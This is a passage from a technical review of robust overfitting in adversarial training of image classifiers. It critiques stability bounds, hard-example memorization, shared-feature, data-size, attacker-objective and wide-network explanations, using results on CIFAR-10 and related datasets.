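The last term fails to vanish because of an artefact of the proof. The event δ_T < c′ includes pairs of runs that are identical because SGD never drew the differing example. Identical models face identical attacks and have identical losses, yet the proof uses the maximum distance between perturbations, 2ε√d, for these pairs too. Excluding them leaves only the probability that the runs have separated but by less than c′, which is at most T/n. The last term becomes L_x · 2ε√d · T/n, which vanishes as n grows with T fixed, as it does for a smooth attack. The theorem therefore doesn't show that sign-PGD differs in kind from its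 smooth versions.

The bound's growth with T is a more serious problem. For a harmless attack that leaves every image unchanged, q_c(π) = 0 and the sum is still about 2ᵀ⁺¹. With L = β = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound on E[δ_T] passes 1 at step 14 of about 78,000. Part of this growth comes from replacing α with 1/β, which makes the bound the same for small and large steps. If α = 0.01 is kept in the recursion, the bound passes 1 at about step 1,000, which is still in the third epoch. Convexity makes the bound linear in T, but only for the harmless attack. If L_z q_c(π)/β is only 0.01, the convex bound passes 1 after about 550 steps.

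With the constants above, Tian and Mao's nonconvex bound is larger at every T than the simple limit of T/n, which holds for any attack if the loss lies between 0 and 1. This leaves only the theory's qualitative prediction that models trained with less expansive attacks should generalize better.

### Training with smoother attacks

Tian and Mao tested the prediction by replacing the sign function with tanh(γa), with γ from 1 to 100,000. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with the usual step schedule and a ten-step attack at ε = 8/255. They repeated the experiment on SVHN and, with a 34-layer Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-100. After training, they measured each model's error on clean images, under the tanh attack used in its training, and under sign-PGD.

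As γ decreased, the gap between training and test error narrowed under all three measures and on all three datasets. At γ = 100,000, which is practically equivalent to using the sign function, test error under the training attack rose after the first drop in the learning rate while training error kept falling. This rise did not occur at γ = 10. Raw-gradient PGD also kept the gap small throughout training.

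Tian and Mao also tested whether the sign function is special. Sign-PGD is a case of steepest ascent, which approximates the loss as linear near the current input and takes the step inside a small ℓp ball that most increases this approximation. For p = ∞, the step follows the sign of the gradient. For p = 2, it follows the gradient divided by its length, and for p = 1, it changes only the input value with the largest gradient. They trained networks with p between 1 and 8, always clipping the perturbed input to the same ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The gap tended to grow with p and exceeded 30 percentage points for nearly all p ≥ 1.3. The test error rose late in training with p = 2 and p = 6, but not with p = 1.

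They attribute this trend to a lemma, which states that if every coordinate of the gradient has size at least r, the step rule for norm p has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/(r·d^(1/p)). This lower bound increases with p, and on CIFAR-10 it is 3,072 times as large at p = ∞ as at p = 1. But expansiveness depends on the Lipschitz constant multiplied by the attack's step size, and they chose the step sizes so that the balls had equal volume. By their formula, the step for p = 1 is about 1,130 times as long as the step for p = ∞, and the step for p = 2 about 27 times as long, each measured in its own norm. The lower bound multiplied by the step size therefore rises by less than a factor of three between p = 1 and p = ∞.

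The network generalizes well against the p = 1 attack for a simpler reason, which is that the attack does very little. Each step changes one input value by a huge amount, and clipping cuts that change back to ε = 8/255. Ten steps can therefore alter at most ten of the 3,072 values in an image.

### More stable, or just weaker?

The same doubt applies to the tanh and raw-gradient runs. Tian and Mao kept κ = 2/255 for every version, so a smaller γ also makes the attack move less. A pixel needs an average gradient of 0.4 to reach the edge of the ball in ten raw-gradient steps, and if all 3,072 values had such gradients, the whole gradient would have a length of about 22. Cross-entropy gradients also shrink towards zero on images that the network classifies confidently. A raw-gradient attack is therefore weaker on the training images the network has fitted, whereas sign-PGD moves each pixel by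 the full step however small its gradient is.

In the experiments used to support this view, models trained with a small γ or with raw gradients had high error under sign-PGD even on the training images. This weakens the argument, because a model can have a small gap between training and test error under sign-PGD by failing on both sets.

Some algebra makes the trade explicit. Write R_S(π) for the average training loss under the training attack, and R_S(J*) and R(J*) for the training and population losses under an exact attack J*. Then

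R(J*) = R_S(π) + [R_S(J*) − R_S(π)] + [R(J*) − R_S(J*)].

The last bracket is the robust generalization gap, and the middle one is the loss on training data that the training attack failed to find. A smoother attack can shrink the last bracket while enlarging the middle one, so only the total measures how robust the model is.

Tian and Mao themselves report the vulnerability to sign-PGD and conclude that the sign function helps inner maximization but harms generalization. Tian's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, extends the joint paper. It calls the middle bracket the robustness gap and analyses how it depends on the number of attack steps K. The bound on expansiveness grows with K. For a loss that is concave in the input, the shortfall of raw-gradient PGD from the true maximum shrinks like 1/K, so a longer attack is stronger but potentially less stable.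 Without concavity, which networks lack, the bound on the shortfall levels off at a positive constant. Both sides of this trade-off are upper bounds, so the trade-off is a plausible conjecture and not a theorem about trained networks. It also conflicts with Xing and colleagues' argument that a more accurate attack improves stability.

Two earlier results help separate the effect of an attack's strength from that of its smoothness, but they support different conclusions. Wei and colleagues found only a slight late decline at ε = 2/255, so a weak attack can remove most of robust overfitting by itself. But Wang, Liu and Gao found a generalization gap that was already large at 2/255, which suggests that reducing the radius doesn't close the gap as smoothing the attack seemed to. A decisive experiment would compare the gaps for a smooth attack and a sign attack that achieve the same robust loss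 on the training images, but the tanh experiment didn't match the attacks in this way.

For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, even the exact worst-case input jumps when a weight crosses zero, so the sign function is not an arbitrary choice that better engineering could remove. Part of the instability that Tian and Mao attribute to the algorithm therefore comes from the min-max problem itself.

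They also found that clean test error fell as γ decreased, and suggested that the known trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy might be a side effect of sign-PGD. But adversarial training approaches ordinary training as the attack weakens, which would lower clean error in any case. They acknowledge that they have only an upper bound, which may not be enough to explain poor generalization, though they think the experiments support it.

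### The attack late in training

Other experiments in Tian's thesis follow a single adversarial training run, so they avoid comparing strong and weak attacks. Tian saved the model at various epochs and used PGD to perturb the training and test images against each saved model. For each one, Tian then trained a new network in the ordinary way on the perturbed training images and measured its error on the perturbed test images.

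On CIFAR-10, the fresh network's error was 3.6% with the model saved at epoch 80 and 27.7% with the one saved at epoch 120. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49.0% over the same span. Robust overfitting also began between these epochs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust overfitting did not occur and the fresh network's error stayed low. Heavier weight decay in the adversarial run reduced both the robust generalization gap and the fresh network's error, and lighter weight decay increased both.

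Tian links the change to local dispersion, which measures how much the attack's output varies when random noise shifts the image slightly. Estimates at three noise levels all rose during training. Local dispersion measures sensitivity to the input, whereas expansiveness measures sensitivity to the parameters, so these estimates don't test the stability theorem. They can track when the attack's behavior changes during training, but q_c cannot, because it is a supremum over all parameters and has the same value at epoch 80 as at epoch 120.

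It is unclear which change causes the other, if either does. The learning rate drop at epoch 100, in the middle of the interval, could produce both. Tian does not explain why the attack becomes more dispersive.

### Updating the attack and the model together

Each attack step in ordinary PGD training requires its own backward pass through the network. Shafahi and colleagues proposed free adversarial training in 2019 to reduce this computation. The algorithm draws a batch and a random starting perturbation. It then computes the gradients with respect to both the parameters and the images in one backward pass, and uses them to take a descent step on the parameters and an ascent step on the perturbation at the same time. It does this m times on the same batch before drawing another, so T updates use only T/m batches.

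Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, asked whether this also makes training more stable. They assumed a loss between 0 and 1 that is Lipschitz and smooth in the parameters and the perturbation, an ℓ2 ball, and parameter steps that decay like c/t. They did not assume convexity in θ or concavity in the input. For standard training with an exact attack, their bound on the gap is of order

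(T/n)^(λ/(λ+1)), with λ = βc.

For free training it is of order

T^(λ_F/(λ_F+1))/n, with λ_F = βc(1 + βc/m + κψβ)^(m−1).

Here κ is the length of an attack step, and 1/ψ is a lower limit on the length of the input gradient throughout training. At fixed T, the free bound falls like 1/n, while the standard bound falls more slowly. If T grows in proportion to n, the standard bound stays constant, but the free bound still shrinks.

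The limit on the gradient is necessary because the attack divides the gradient by its length, and when that length is near zero, a small change in the gradient can cause a large change in the result. With the limit, the resulting direction changes by at most ψ times the change in the gradient. This argument does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks, whose steps follow the sign function and can jump even when the gradient is long, so the theorem covers only half of the experiments.

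Free training's theoretical advantage comes more from a difference in assumptions than from simultaneous updates. For standard training, Cheng and colleagues assume an exact attack, whose outputs for two models may be 2ε apart however close the models are. For free training, they track the gradient steps that produce the attack. In practice, PGD training also computes its attacks by gradient steps. Applying the same argument to K normalized steps gives λ = βc(1 + κψβ)ᴷ, which is almost the same as λ_F when K = m − 1. In this theory, short attacks are more stable than long ones, whether or not the parameters are updated at the same time.

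The advantage also mostly disappears with the measured constants. Cheng and colleagues recorded gradient lengths during training and found a minimum of around 0.001, so ψ is about 1,000. With β = c = 1, m = 4 and attack steps of length 128/255, λ_F is about 130 million. The exponent of T is then indistinguishable from 1, and the bound amounts to the probability that the algorithm has drawn the differing example. Standard training satisfies the same bound.

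The experiments are more favourable. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, and VGG-19, an older image network, on SVHN. All methods made about the same number of parameter updates, and all models were tested against a standard PGD attack. The radii were 128/255 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, except on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ℓ∞ radius was 4/255. The table gives robust test accuracy in percent and its gap to training accuracy in percentage points, both measured at the end of training.

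| Dataset | Attack | PGD-10: test | PGD-10: gap | Free, m = 4: test | Free, m = 4: gap | Free, m = 8: test | Free, m = 8: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 65.6 | 34.4 | 66.0 | 20.4 | 65.4 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.7 | 51.4 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 48.2 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 36.6 | 46.3 | 37.8 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 20.3 | 75.7 | 22.4 | 30.5 | 24.9 | 11.8 |
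| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ2 | 23.0 | 77.0 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 23.6 | 41.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 13.9 | 86.1 | 14.5 | 85.3 | 15.7 | 44.5 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 61.2 | 38.8 | 60.8 | 34.3 | 61.6 | 31.9 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 38.8 | 50.1 | 42.7 | 12.7 | 46.7 | 10.0 |

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that free training uses a weaker adversary, but every model faced the same strong attack at the end, so the objection to the tanh experiments applies less here. Free training reached similar or higher robust test accuracy in every row. It also did better against black-box attacks, which do not use the target network's gradients, so its accuracy is unlikely to come from gradients that merely mislead PGD.

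The ℓ2 rows count against a narrow version of Tian and Mao's claim. Those attacks don't use a sign function, but standard training still left gaps of 34 to 77 points.

Simultaneous updating explains less than the table may suggest. On Tiny-ImageNet, free training with m = 4 still fitted almost every attacked training image, and the gap was nearly as large as with PGD. The gap closed only at larger m, where training accuracy fell to between 60% and 65%. Results from single-step training also support this view. Its λ, which is βc(1 + κψβ), is smaller than λ_F for m = 4 if the attack steps are equally long, but its ℓ∞ gap on CIFAR-10 was 42.5 points, compared with 17.4 for free training. Although λ_F increases with m, free training's ℓ2 gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.4 points at m = 2 to 6.9 at m = 10. Larger m means fewer passes over the data, which may matter more than the order of the attack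 and parameter updates.

Cheng and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 models stopped at epoch 50 under the ℓ∞ attack. Free training had a smaller gap than standard training (1.6 points versus 6.6), but its robust test accuracy was also lower (35.4% versus 47.1%). The standard model at epoch 50 was already slightly better than the free model with m = 4 at the end of its run.

They also combined free updates with TRADES. Under the ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10, this cut the gap from 33.0 to 15.1 points and raised robust test accuracy from 66.2% to 68.0%. Under the ℓ∞ attack, it cut the gap from 35.4 to 11.5 points, but robust test accuracy fell from 50.1% to 48.7%.

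## The view that the data or the objective is to blame

Most stability bounds have the same value for easy and difficult training images. Several groups think the difficult images cause robust overfitting, because once a network has learned what it can from the data, it memorizes the images it cannot otherwise fit. Other proposed causes are the size of the training set, the loss that the attacker maximizes, and the way very wide networks learn.

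### Memorizing hard examples

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average loss on their attacked versions over a whole training run. Some of the hardest images, those with the highest loss, were ambiguous or mislabelled. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with PGD at ε = 8/255, using only the 10,000 easiest images, 10,000 random ones or the 10,000 hardest. Robust test accuracy fell late in training with the random images and fell more with the hardest, but did not fall with the easiest. Ordinary training on the hardest images caused no severe overfitting.

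When they trained on the full set, the loss fell fastest on the easiest images at first. Late in training, it fell fastest on the hard ones, as robust test error was rising. This explains when robust test error rises better than a bound that grows with the sum of the step sizes, because the network fits the hard images only after fitting the rest. Hard images are still useful. When Liu and colleagues added training images in order of difficulty, the larger sets gave better models, as long as training stopped early.

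In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attributed robust overfitting to the training labels. With standard labels, the network is trained to be fully confident in one class at every point of the perturbation ball, which may be the wrong target for an image near a class boundary. They observed no robust overfitting at small ε, where the labels should suit the attacked images better. They also ranked the training images by robust loss for two networks trained from different random seeds. The rankings were similar (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85), so the difficulty of fitting an image comes mostly from the data.

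Their most direct test used co-teaching, in which two networks filter each other's training samples to avoid noisy labels. Robust accuracy fell from 52.6% at the best checkpoint to 44.9% at the last with standard PGD training, but only from 51.3% to 50.5% with co-teaching. A penalty that kept each prediction close to a running average of earlier ones had a similar effect, with robust accuracy falling from a higher peak of 55.8% to 54.8%.

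The label-noise explanation doesn't easily account for results at large radii. Labels should become less appropriate as ε grows, which should make the decline larger, but the decline that Wei and colleagues measured shrinks above 8/255. Correct labels also don't conflict with each other at the usual radius. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are at least 0.21 apart on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, so balls of radius 8/255 ≈ 0.03 around them do not overlap. The paper proves that, for clean, well-separated data and a small enough radius, infinitely many networks have almost no robust training error and still generalize well under attack. The proof constructs such networks and doesn't show that SGD finds them, but it does mean that fitting every attacked training image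 need not harm robustness, so the harm must come from how the network fits the hard ones.

### Examples beyond a network's capacity

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proposes a mechanism. The study trained 60 models on CIFAR-10 for each of four architectures, using six training methods and ten random seeds. It calls a training image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 models misclassified it, each at its most robust epoch. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet.

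Its theory concerns a two-layer network and images made of patches. One patch carries the signal and the others carry random noise. In most images the signal is a feature that the network can represent, but a few images are unlearnable because their signal is a feature it cannot represent. The network first learns the representable feature, and the gradients from the images that contain it then fade. The unlearnable images keep a high loss, which the network can reduce only by memorizing the noise in their other patches. This takes a number of steps proportional to n/α. A new image contains almost none of the memorized noise, but an attacker can add it. The robust test error of the trained network tends to zero if there are no unlearnable images, but is at least about one half if there are.

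These two phases make robust accuracy rise and then fall, whereas a stability bound only grows with T. The mechanism may also explain why clean accuracy stays high, since the memorized noise reduces accuracy only when an attacker adds it. The waiting time is proportional to n, which is consistent with the benefit of extra data.

However, CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows only a handful of unlearnable images, at most on the order of the logarithm of the input dimension, while about 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set was unlearnable for ResNet-18. It also requires the input dimension to be at least of order n². More seriously, the training attack can change only the signal patch, while the test attack can change the whole image, so the network never trains against the perturbation that defeats it. A training attack on the noise patches might have discouraged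 the memorization.

Larger networks also pose a problem for the theory. They leave far fewer images unlearned, but Rice and colleagues' widest network still lost 7 points of robust accuracy after its best checkpoint. This is consistent with the theory, which requires only a few unlearnable images, but then the number of such images is a poor predictor of how much robust accuracy falls.

In the study's controlled experiment on subsets of CIFAR-10, replacing up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones made robust overfitting in ResNet-18 worse. The study also tested adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from a robust teacher's predicted probabilities instead of the usual labels. It compared a teacher that was confident on the unlearnable images, with an average entropy of 0.06, to one that was very uncertain, with an entropy of 1.88 out of a possible 2.30. Averaged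 over five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from its peak by 7.2 points for students of the confident teacher and 0.5 points for students of the uncertain one.

The two teachers also differ in architecture, and the second may be uncertain about learnable images too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the unlearnable ones. But it does show that the generalization gap can persist with little late decline. Students of the uncertain teacher hardly declined, yet their robust training accuracy was still 28 points above their robust test accuracy.

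### Memorization as a source of instability

Memorization and instability are compatible explanations. By the swap argument, the expected generalization gap is the average drop in loss on an example when it is added to the training set. The drop is small for an image that the network could have learned from similar ones, and large for a hard example that it can only memorize.

A short lemma by More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, makes the connection exact for squared loss. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, let R̂ be the clean training loss, and let the predictor change by at most L_f per unit change in its input. Then

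robust generalization gap ≥ σ² − (√R̂ + L_fε)².

No predictor can have a population loss below σ², and the attack cannot raise the training loss above the second term. If L_fε is small, a predictor that fits the labels more closely than the noise allows must therefore have a gap between the two losses. An algorithm that always produces such predictors has a uniform stability constant at least as large as the lemma's lower bound on this gap. But the lemma also holds at ε = 0, and the bound decreases as ε grows. The lemma explains why memorizing noisy labels is unstable, but not why this is a bigger problem in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

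Liu and colleagues help to fill this gap with upper bounds on how fast a trained network's output can change with its input. At ε = 2/255, the bound was 12 times as large for a network trained on the hardest images as for one trained on the easiest, and at 8/255 it was 39 times as large. Hard images and a large radius together may therefore produce steeper networks, which would increase constants that the stability theorems treat as fixed. The true rates of change may differ less than these upper bounds do.

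Liu and colleagues' theory for linear models is less informative. It shows that training on harder examples gives a higher robust test error, but in its setting adversarial training converges to the same maximum-margin classifier as ordinary training. The perturbation radius matters only for the attack at test time, so the theorem cannot explain why adversarial training makes a model worse.

Dong and colleagues also provide direct evidence of the gradient jumps that the stability accounts rely on. They moved the parameters of an untrained network slightly in a random direction and recomputed the attacks. The gradient of the robust loss changed abruptly, while the gradients of the clean loss and of TRADES changed more smoothly. Part of the abrupt change may come from PGD's random starting point, which can alter the attack even if the parameters don't change. They also took the measurement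 at the start of training, long before robust overfitting begins.

With random labels, PGD training failed to converge, while TRADES fitted almost every attacked training image. The two methods also differed on SVHN with its true labels, where robust accuracy fell by 7.5 points after its peak under PGD training and by 2.5 points under TRADES. This gap would be expected if gradient jumps contribute to the decline, although the two methods differ in other ways.

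### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues argue that in adversarial training, a network learns features shared between classes early and later drops them to reduce its training loss further. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, so wheels help tell a car from a frog but not from a truck. Relying on wheels also raises the network's score for "truck" on an image of a car, which adds to the robust loss.

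To measure this, they recorded how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributes to the score of the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged the contributions within each class, compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, and added up the positive similarities. For PreActResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. The later fall was smaller at larger radii (16.6 at 8/255, 10.2 at 12/255 and 9.1 at 16/255), and the loss of robust accuracy also shrinks as the radius grows.

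A toy model with three classes shows how training can discard a useful feature. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two classes. When a feature is present, its value has mean μ and standard deviation s. The loss is the negative of the smallest margin over the two rival classes under attack, plus a penalty on large weights. The weights that minimize it are proportional to

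μ − 2ε for a class's own feature, and μ − s/√π − 2ε for a shared one,

with zero in place of any negative value. The own feature counts equally against both rivals, whereas a different shared feature counts against each of them. The attacker picks the rival with the weaker evidence, which costs s/√π on average. Once ε exceeds (μ − s/√π)/2, training therefore ignores the shared features entirely, although giving them some weight would make robust classification more accurate.

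The weights in this model minimize the expected loss over the whole distribution, not over a finite training set. The model describes a conflict between loss and accuracy, so it cannot explain why robust loss rises on test data while falling on training data, as Rice and colleagues observed. The feature score also predicts robust accuracy poorly over a whole run. At epoch 10 the score was almost twice its final value, but robust accuracy was lower (36.9% against 42.5%).

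Wei and colleagues did not vary the use of shared features while keeping everything else fixed, so dropping these features could be a cause of the decline or a by-product of memorization, which they also mention as part of the process. A stability account could still hold in either case, since a network that relies on details of individual training images would be sensitive to replacing one of those images.

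### More data

Wang and colleagues added 500,000 generated images to the 50,000 originals and found that this almost eliminated robust overfitting, at least for a fixed amount of training. This result is hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' explanation, because more data does not reduce the term they blame for robust overfitting.

However, the extra images may only have postponed the decline. With eleven times as many images and the same number of updates, the network sees each image one-eleventh as often on average. Without generated images, robust accuracy in the 400-epoch run peaked after 86 passes over the data. If the decline starts once the network has seen each image that often, training on 550,000 images would need as many updates as about 950 passes over the original set to reach that point, but training ended after the equivalent of 400. With 100,000 generated images, the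 decline would start after the equivalent of about 260 passes, which leaves time for part of it, and Wang and colleagues did find an intermediate decline. Training on the largest dataset for many more updates would show whether the extra images prevent the decline or only delay it.

Training on generated images is also associated with higher peak robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) evaluated a 28-layer Wide ResNet that Wang and colleagues had trained on such images. It kept 67.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues' network of the same depth and width reached 56.8% at its best checkpoint, under a weaker attack. The two networks' training methods also differ, so the data may not account for the whole improvement.

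When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a robust 34-layer Wide ResNet with additional images, its robust performance improved at first but began to fall with further training. At a constant learning rate of 0.001, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.0% to 54.1% after one epoch and 55.5% after five. Giving hard examples less weight and penalizing differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images raised the five-epoch result to 57.0%. Both the amount of data and the handling of hard examples therefore seem to matter.

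A student network does not automatically benefit from the extra data its teacher trained on. The confident teacher in the 2026 distillation study had, judging by its model name, trained on 100 million generated images, but its students still lost 7.2 points after their peak.

### An attacker with the wrong objective

Robey and colleagues trace robust overfitting to the loss that the attacker maximizes. Adversarial training aims to reduce classification errors, but gradient methods need a smooth loss, so the defender and the attacker both use cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0-1 error, so the defender can make the error small by making cross-entropy small. The attacker has no such guarantee, because a perturbation can raise the bound without causing an error.

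Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two outcomes. In the first, the network gives the correct class slightly more than 10% probability and every other class about 10% or less. The loss is close to log 10 ≈ 2.3, but the prediction is correct. In the second, the correct class gets just under 50% and a wrong class just over 50%. The prediction is wrong, although the loss is only about log 2 ≈ 0.7. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first outcome, so it fails to cause a misclassification that it could have caused.

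Their attack, called BETA, maximizes a margin instead. For each wrong class, it searches for the perturbation that most increases that class's score relative to the correct one, then keeps the most damaging of these perturbations. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the resulting image. Robey and colleagues call the game non-zero-sum because the attacker and defender have different objectives. The argument also forms a chapter of Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

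They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and at the last checkpoint. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Training method | PGD-10: best | PGD-10: last | BETA: best | BETA: last | APGD: best | APGD: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.7 | 39.9 | 43.6 | 40.2 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
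| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.9 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 44.0 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 50.0 | 48.7 | 46.9 | 45.9 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

BETA training nearly eliminates the decline, but it requires a separate attack for each of the nine wrong classes. The size of the effect is uncertain because the last PGD-trained model has higher accuracy under APGD than under ten-step PGD, even though APGD should be the stronger attack. Under APGD, ordinary PGD training lost only 1.7 points after its best checkpoint, so there was much less of a decline to remove.

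The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. If an image is misclassified, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2. The share of images that any attacker can cause to be misclassified is therefore at most the average robust loss divided by log 2. This bound requires an exact inner maximization, but it holds even if the loss-maximizing perturbation causes no error. Minimizing the ordinary robust loss does protect the network, especially on images whose robust loss is small, which include many training images late in training.

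The argument also doesn't explain the timing, since the attacker's objective is the same before and after the peak. With two classes, cross-entropy increases as the margin shrinks, so the perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy also minimizes the margin. If the objective were the whole explanation, robust overfitting should not occur in two-class problems when the attacks are exact.

Xiao and colleagues' bound does not depend on the attack, so it cannot explain why BETA would help. Under BETA, the worst input can still jump suddenly, and a change in the most damaging wrong class can also cause such jumps. The result is easier to reconcile with Tian and Mao's view that the attack procedure matters, but Robey and colleagues did not measure whether BETA makes training more stable.

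### Very wide networks

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, derived a formula for the course of adversarial training in very wide networks with squared loss. As the layers widen, a network behaves more and more like a linear function of its parameters. Training then depends on the neural tangent kernel Θ, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at them. Write X for the training inputs and Y for their labels. Averaged over random initializations, the prediction for an input x after training time t is

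f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θ(X, X)Ξ(t))) Y.

In ordinary training, Ξ(t) is simply t times the identity matrix. In adversarial training it is a diagonal matrix with one entry per training example and output,

Ξᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(kᵢκᵢ(τ)) dτ,

where κᵢ(τ) is the strength of the attack on example i at time τ, and kᵢ measures how strongly the initial network responds to changes in that input. The attack in effect speeds up time for each example by a different amount. As t grows, the exponential in the first formula vanishes whatever the individual speeds were, provided the perturbations are small enough. The network ends up with the same predictions as after ordinary training, and so loses the robustness it had gained. Fu and Wang call this degeneration.

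Real networks often change in the predicted direction, gaining clean accuracy while losing robust accuracy. But they don't usually reach the predicted endpoint, because robust overfitting leaves most of their robust accuracy intact.

Fu and Wang tested their formula by optimizing the entries of Ξ directly. They built an infinitely wide network from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used 2,000 attacked images to choose the entries. For a network with three convolutional layers and ε = 8/255, this gave 26.8% robust accuracy, compared with 1.3% for the infinitely wide network without adversarial training. The result shows that Ξ can make such a network more robust, but it doesn't show that a long run of adversarial training would undo the benefit.

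The main reason for doubt is the model's attack, which moves each input at a speed proportional to the network's error on that input. At bounded strength, the perturbation therefore shrinks to zero as the network fits the training set, which does not happen with sign-PGD. The attack also uses the initial network's input gradients and ignores how they change during training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* objects more broadly that networks in this regime cannot explain robustness, citing a 2022 result. Fu and Wang consider that result unrealistic because it requires inputs on the unit sphere.

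If degeneration were the main cause, that would contradict the stability accounts. The attack in the model varies smoothly, so robustness declines without any jumps in the gradient. After long enough training, the network is also exactly as sensitive to replacing a training example as an ordinarily trained network is. The stability accounts instead attribute the late decline to adversarial training becoming less stable than ordinary training.

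## Whether a stability bound can account for falling test accuracy

Each stability account relies on an upper bound on the robust generalization gap, and this bound grows with the number of training steps. Robust overfitting is an observed fall in test accuracy. The bound can explain this fall only if the gap grows when the bound does. The bound should also have a sensible size, grow at the right time and respond to more data as real networks do. Existing bounds have difficulty meeting each of these requirements, although their defenders have partial answers.

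### Unstable training and worse models

The lower bounds that Xing and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues proved are on the distance between two parameter vectors, in variants of an example by Bassily and colleagues, and do not show that test loss rises. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) points out that every solution training reaches in the original example generalizes well. The odd training example drives the parameters of the two runs α√T apart, but both runs have practically zero loss on the common examples.

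Adding a possible test example with loss ‖θ‖ would also make the uniform stability constant large, but the gap would stay close to zero if the data distribution never produced that example.

Instability can also produce a large negative gap, the opposite of overfitting. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs convex problems in which one pass of SGD leaves the training loss far above its minimum, although the test loss is nearly optimal. Later constructions need fewer parameters. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) uses a number quadratic in n, and *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) uses only about n log n.

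Real overfitting requires an unstable algorithm and also bad solutions that fit the training data. Amir and colleagues combined the two for full-batch gradient descent. Each of their examples carries a random string of zeros and ones, one per parameter, and penalizes negative values only in coordinates marked 1. With enough parameters, some coordinates are marked 0 in all n training examples. A slight tilt in the loss lifts exactly these coordinates above zero, and the mechanism of Bassily and colleagues then moves them to about −α one after another. The training examples do not penalize this, but a new example penalizes about half of the moved coordinates. The expected test loss exceeds its minimum by at least

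(1/16) · min{α√T, 1/3}.

A given coordinate is marked 0 in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the theorem requires at least 2ⁿ⁺⁵T parameters. For CIFAR-10, that number has more than 15,000 digits.

Schliserman and colleagues reduced the requirement to order n², and Livni's *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) reduced it to order n. Livni shows that the worst-case error with d parameters and the standard step size is of order d/n + 1/√n. Gradient descent on a convex loss therefore cannot overfit badly once the examples far outnumber the parameters. Image networks don't meet this condition, since a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

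These results do not carry over to SGD automatically, because an SGD step cannot depend on examples that come up later. Vansover-Hager and colleagues found that the protection ends with the first pass. From the end of the second pass on, some convex Lipschitz loss has, with probability at least one half, an excess test loss of order

min{α√T + 1/(αT), 1}.

With the standard step size α = 1/√n, the excess is of order 1/√n after one pass and can be a constant after two.

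In this construction, each example is a random half of a very large collection of well-separated directions, and its loss is roughly the largest component of the parameters θ along any direction in that half. If the collection has more than 2ⁿ directions, then with probability at least one half, some direction appears in none of the n training examples. Moving θ along that direction does not raise the training loss, but it raises the loss on half of all new examples. During the first pass, θ hardly moves, but its tiny shifts encode which examples have come up. In the second pass, the gradients can depend on this information, and they move θ along the direction missing from the training set.

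This is the best support available for the idea that kinks cause overfitting. For a smooth convex loss and the same step size, Hardt and colleagues' bound on the generalization gap after two passes is 4L²/√n, or 0.018 for L = 1 and n = 50,000. With a kinked loss, the gap after two passes can be far larger, and the test loss itself is worse.

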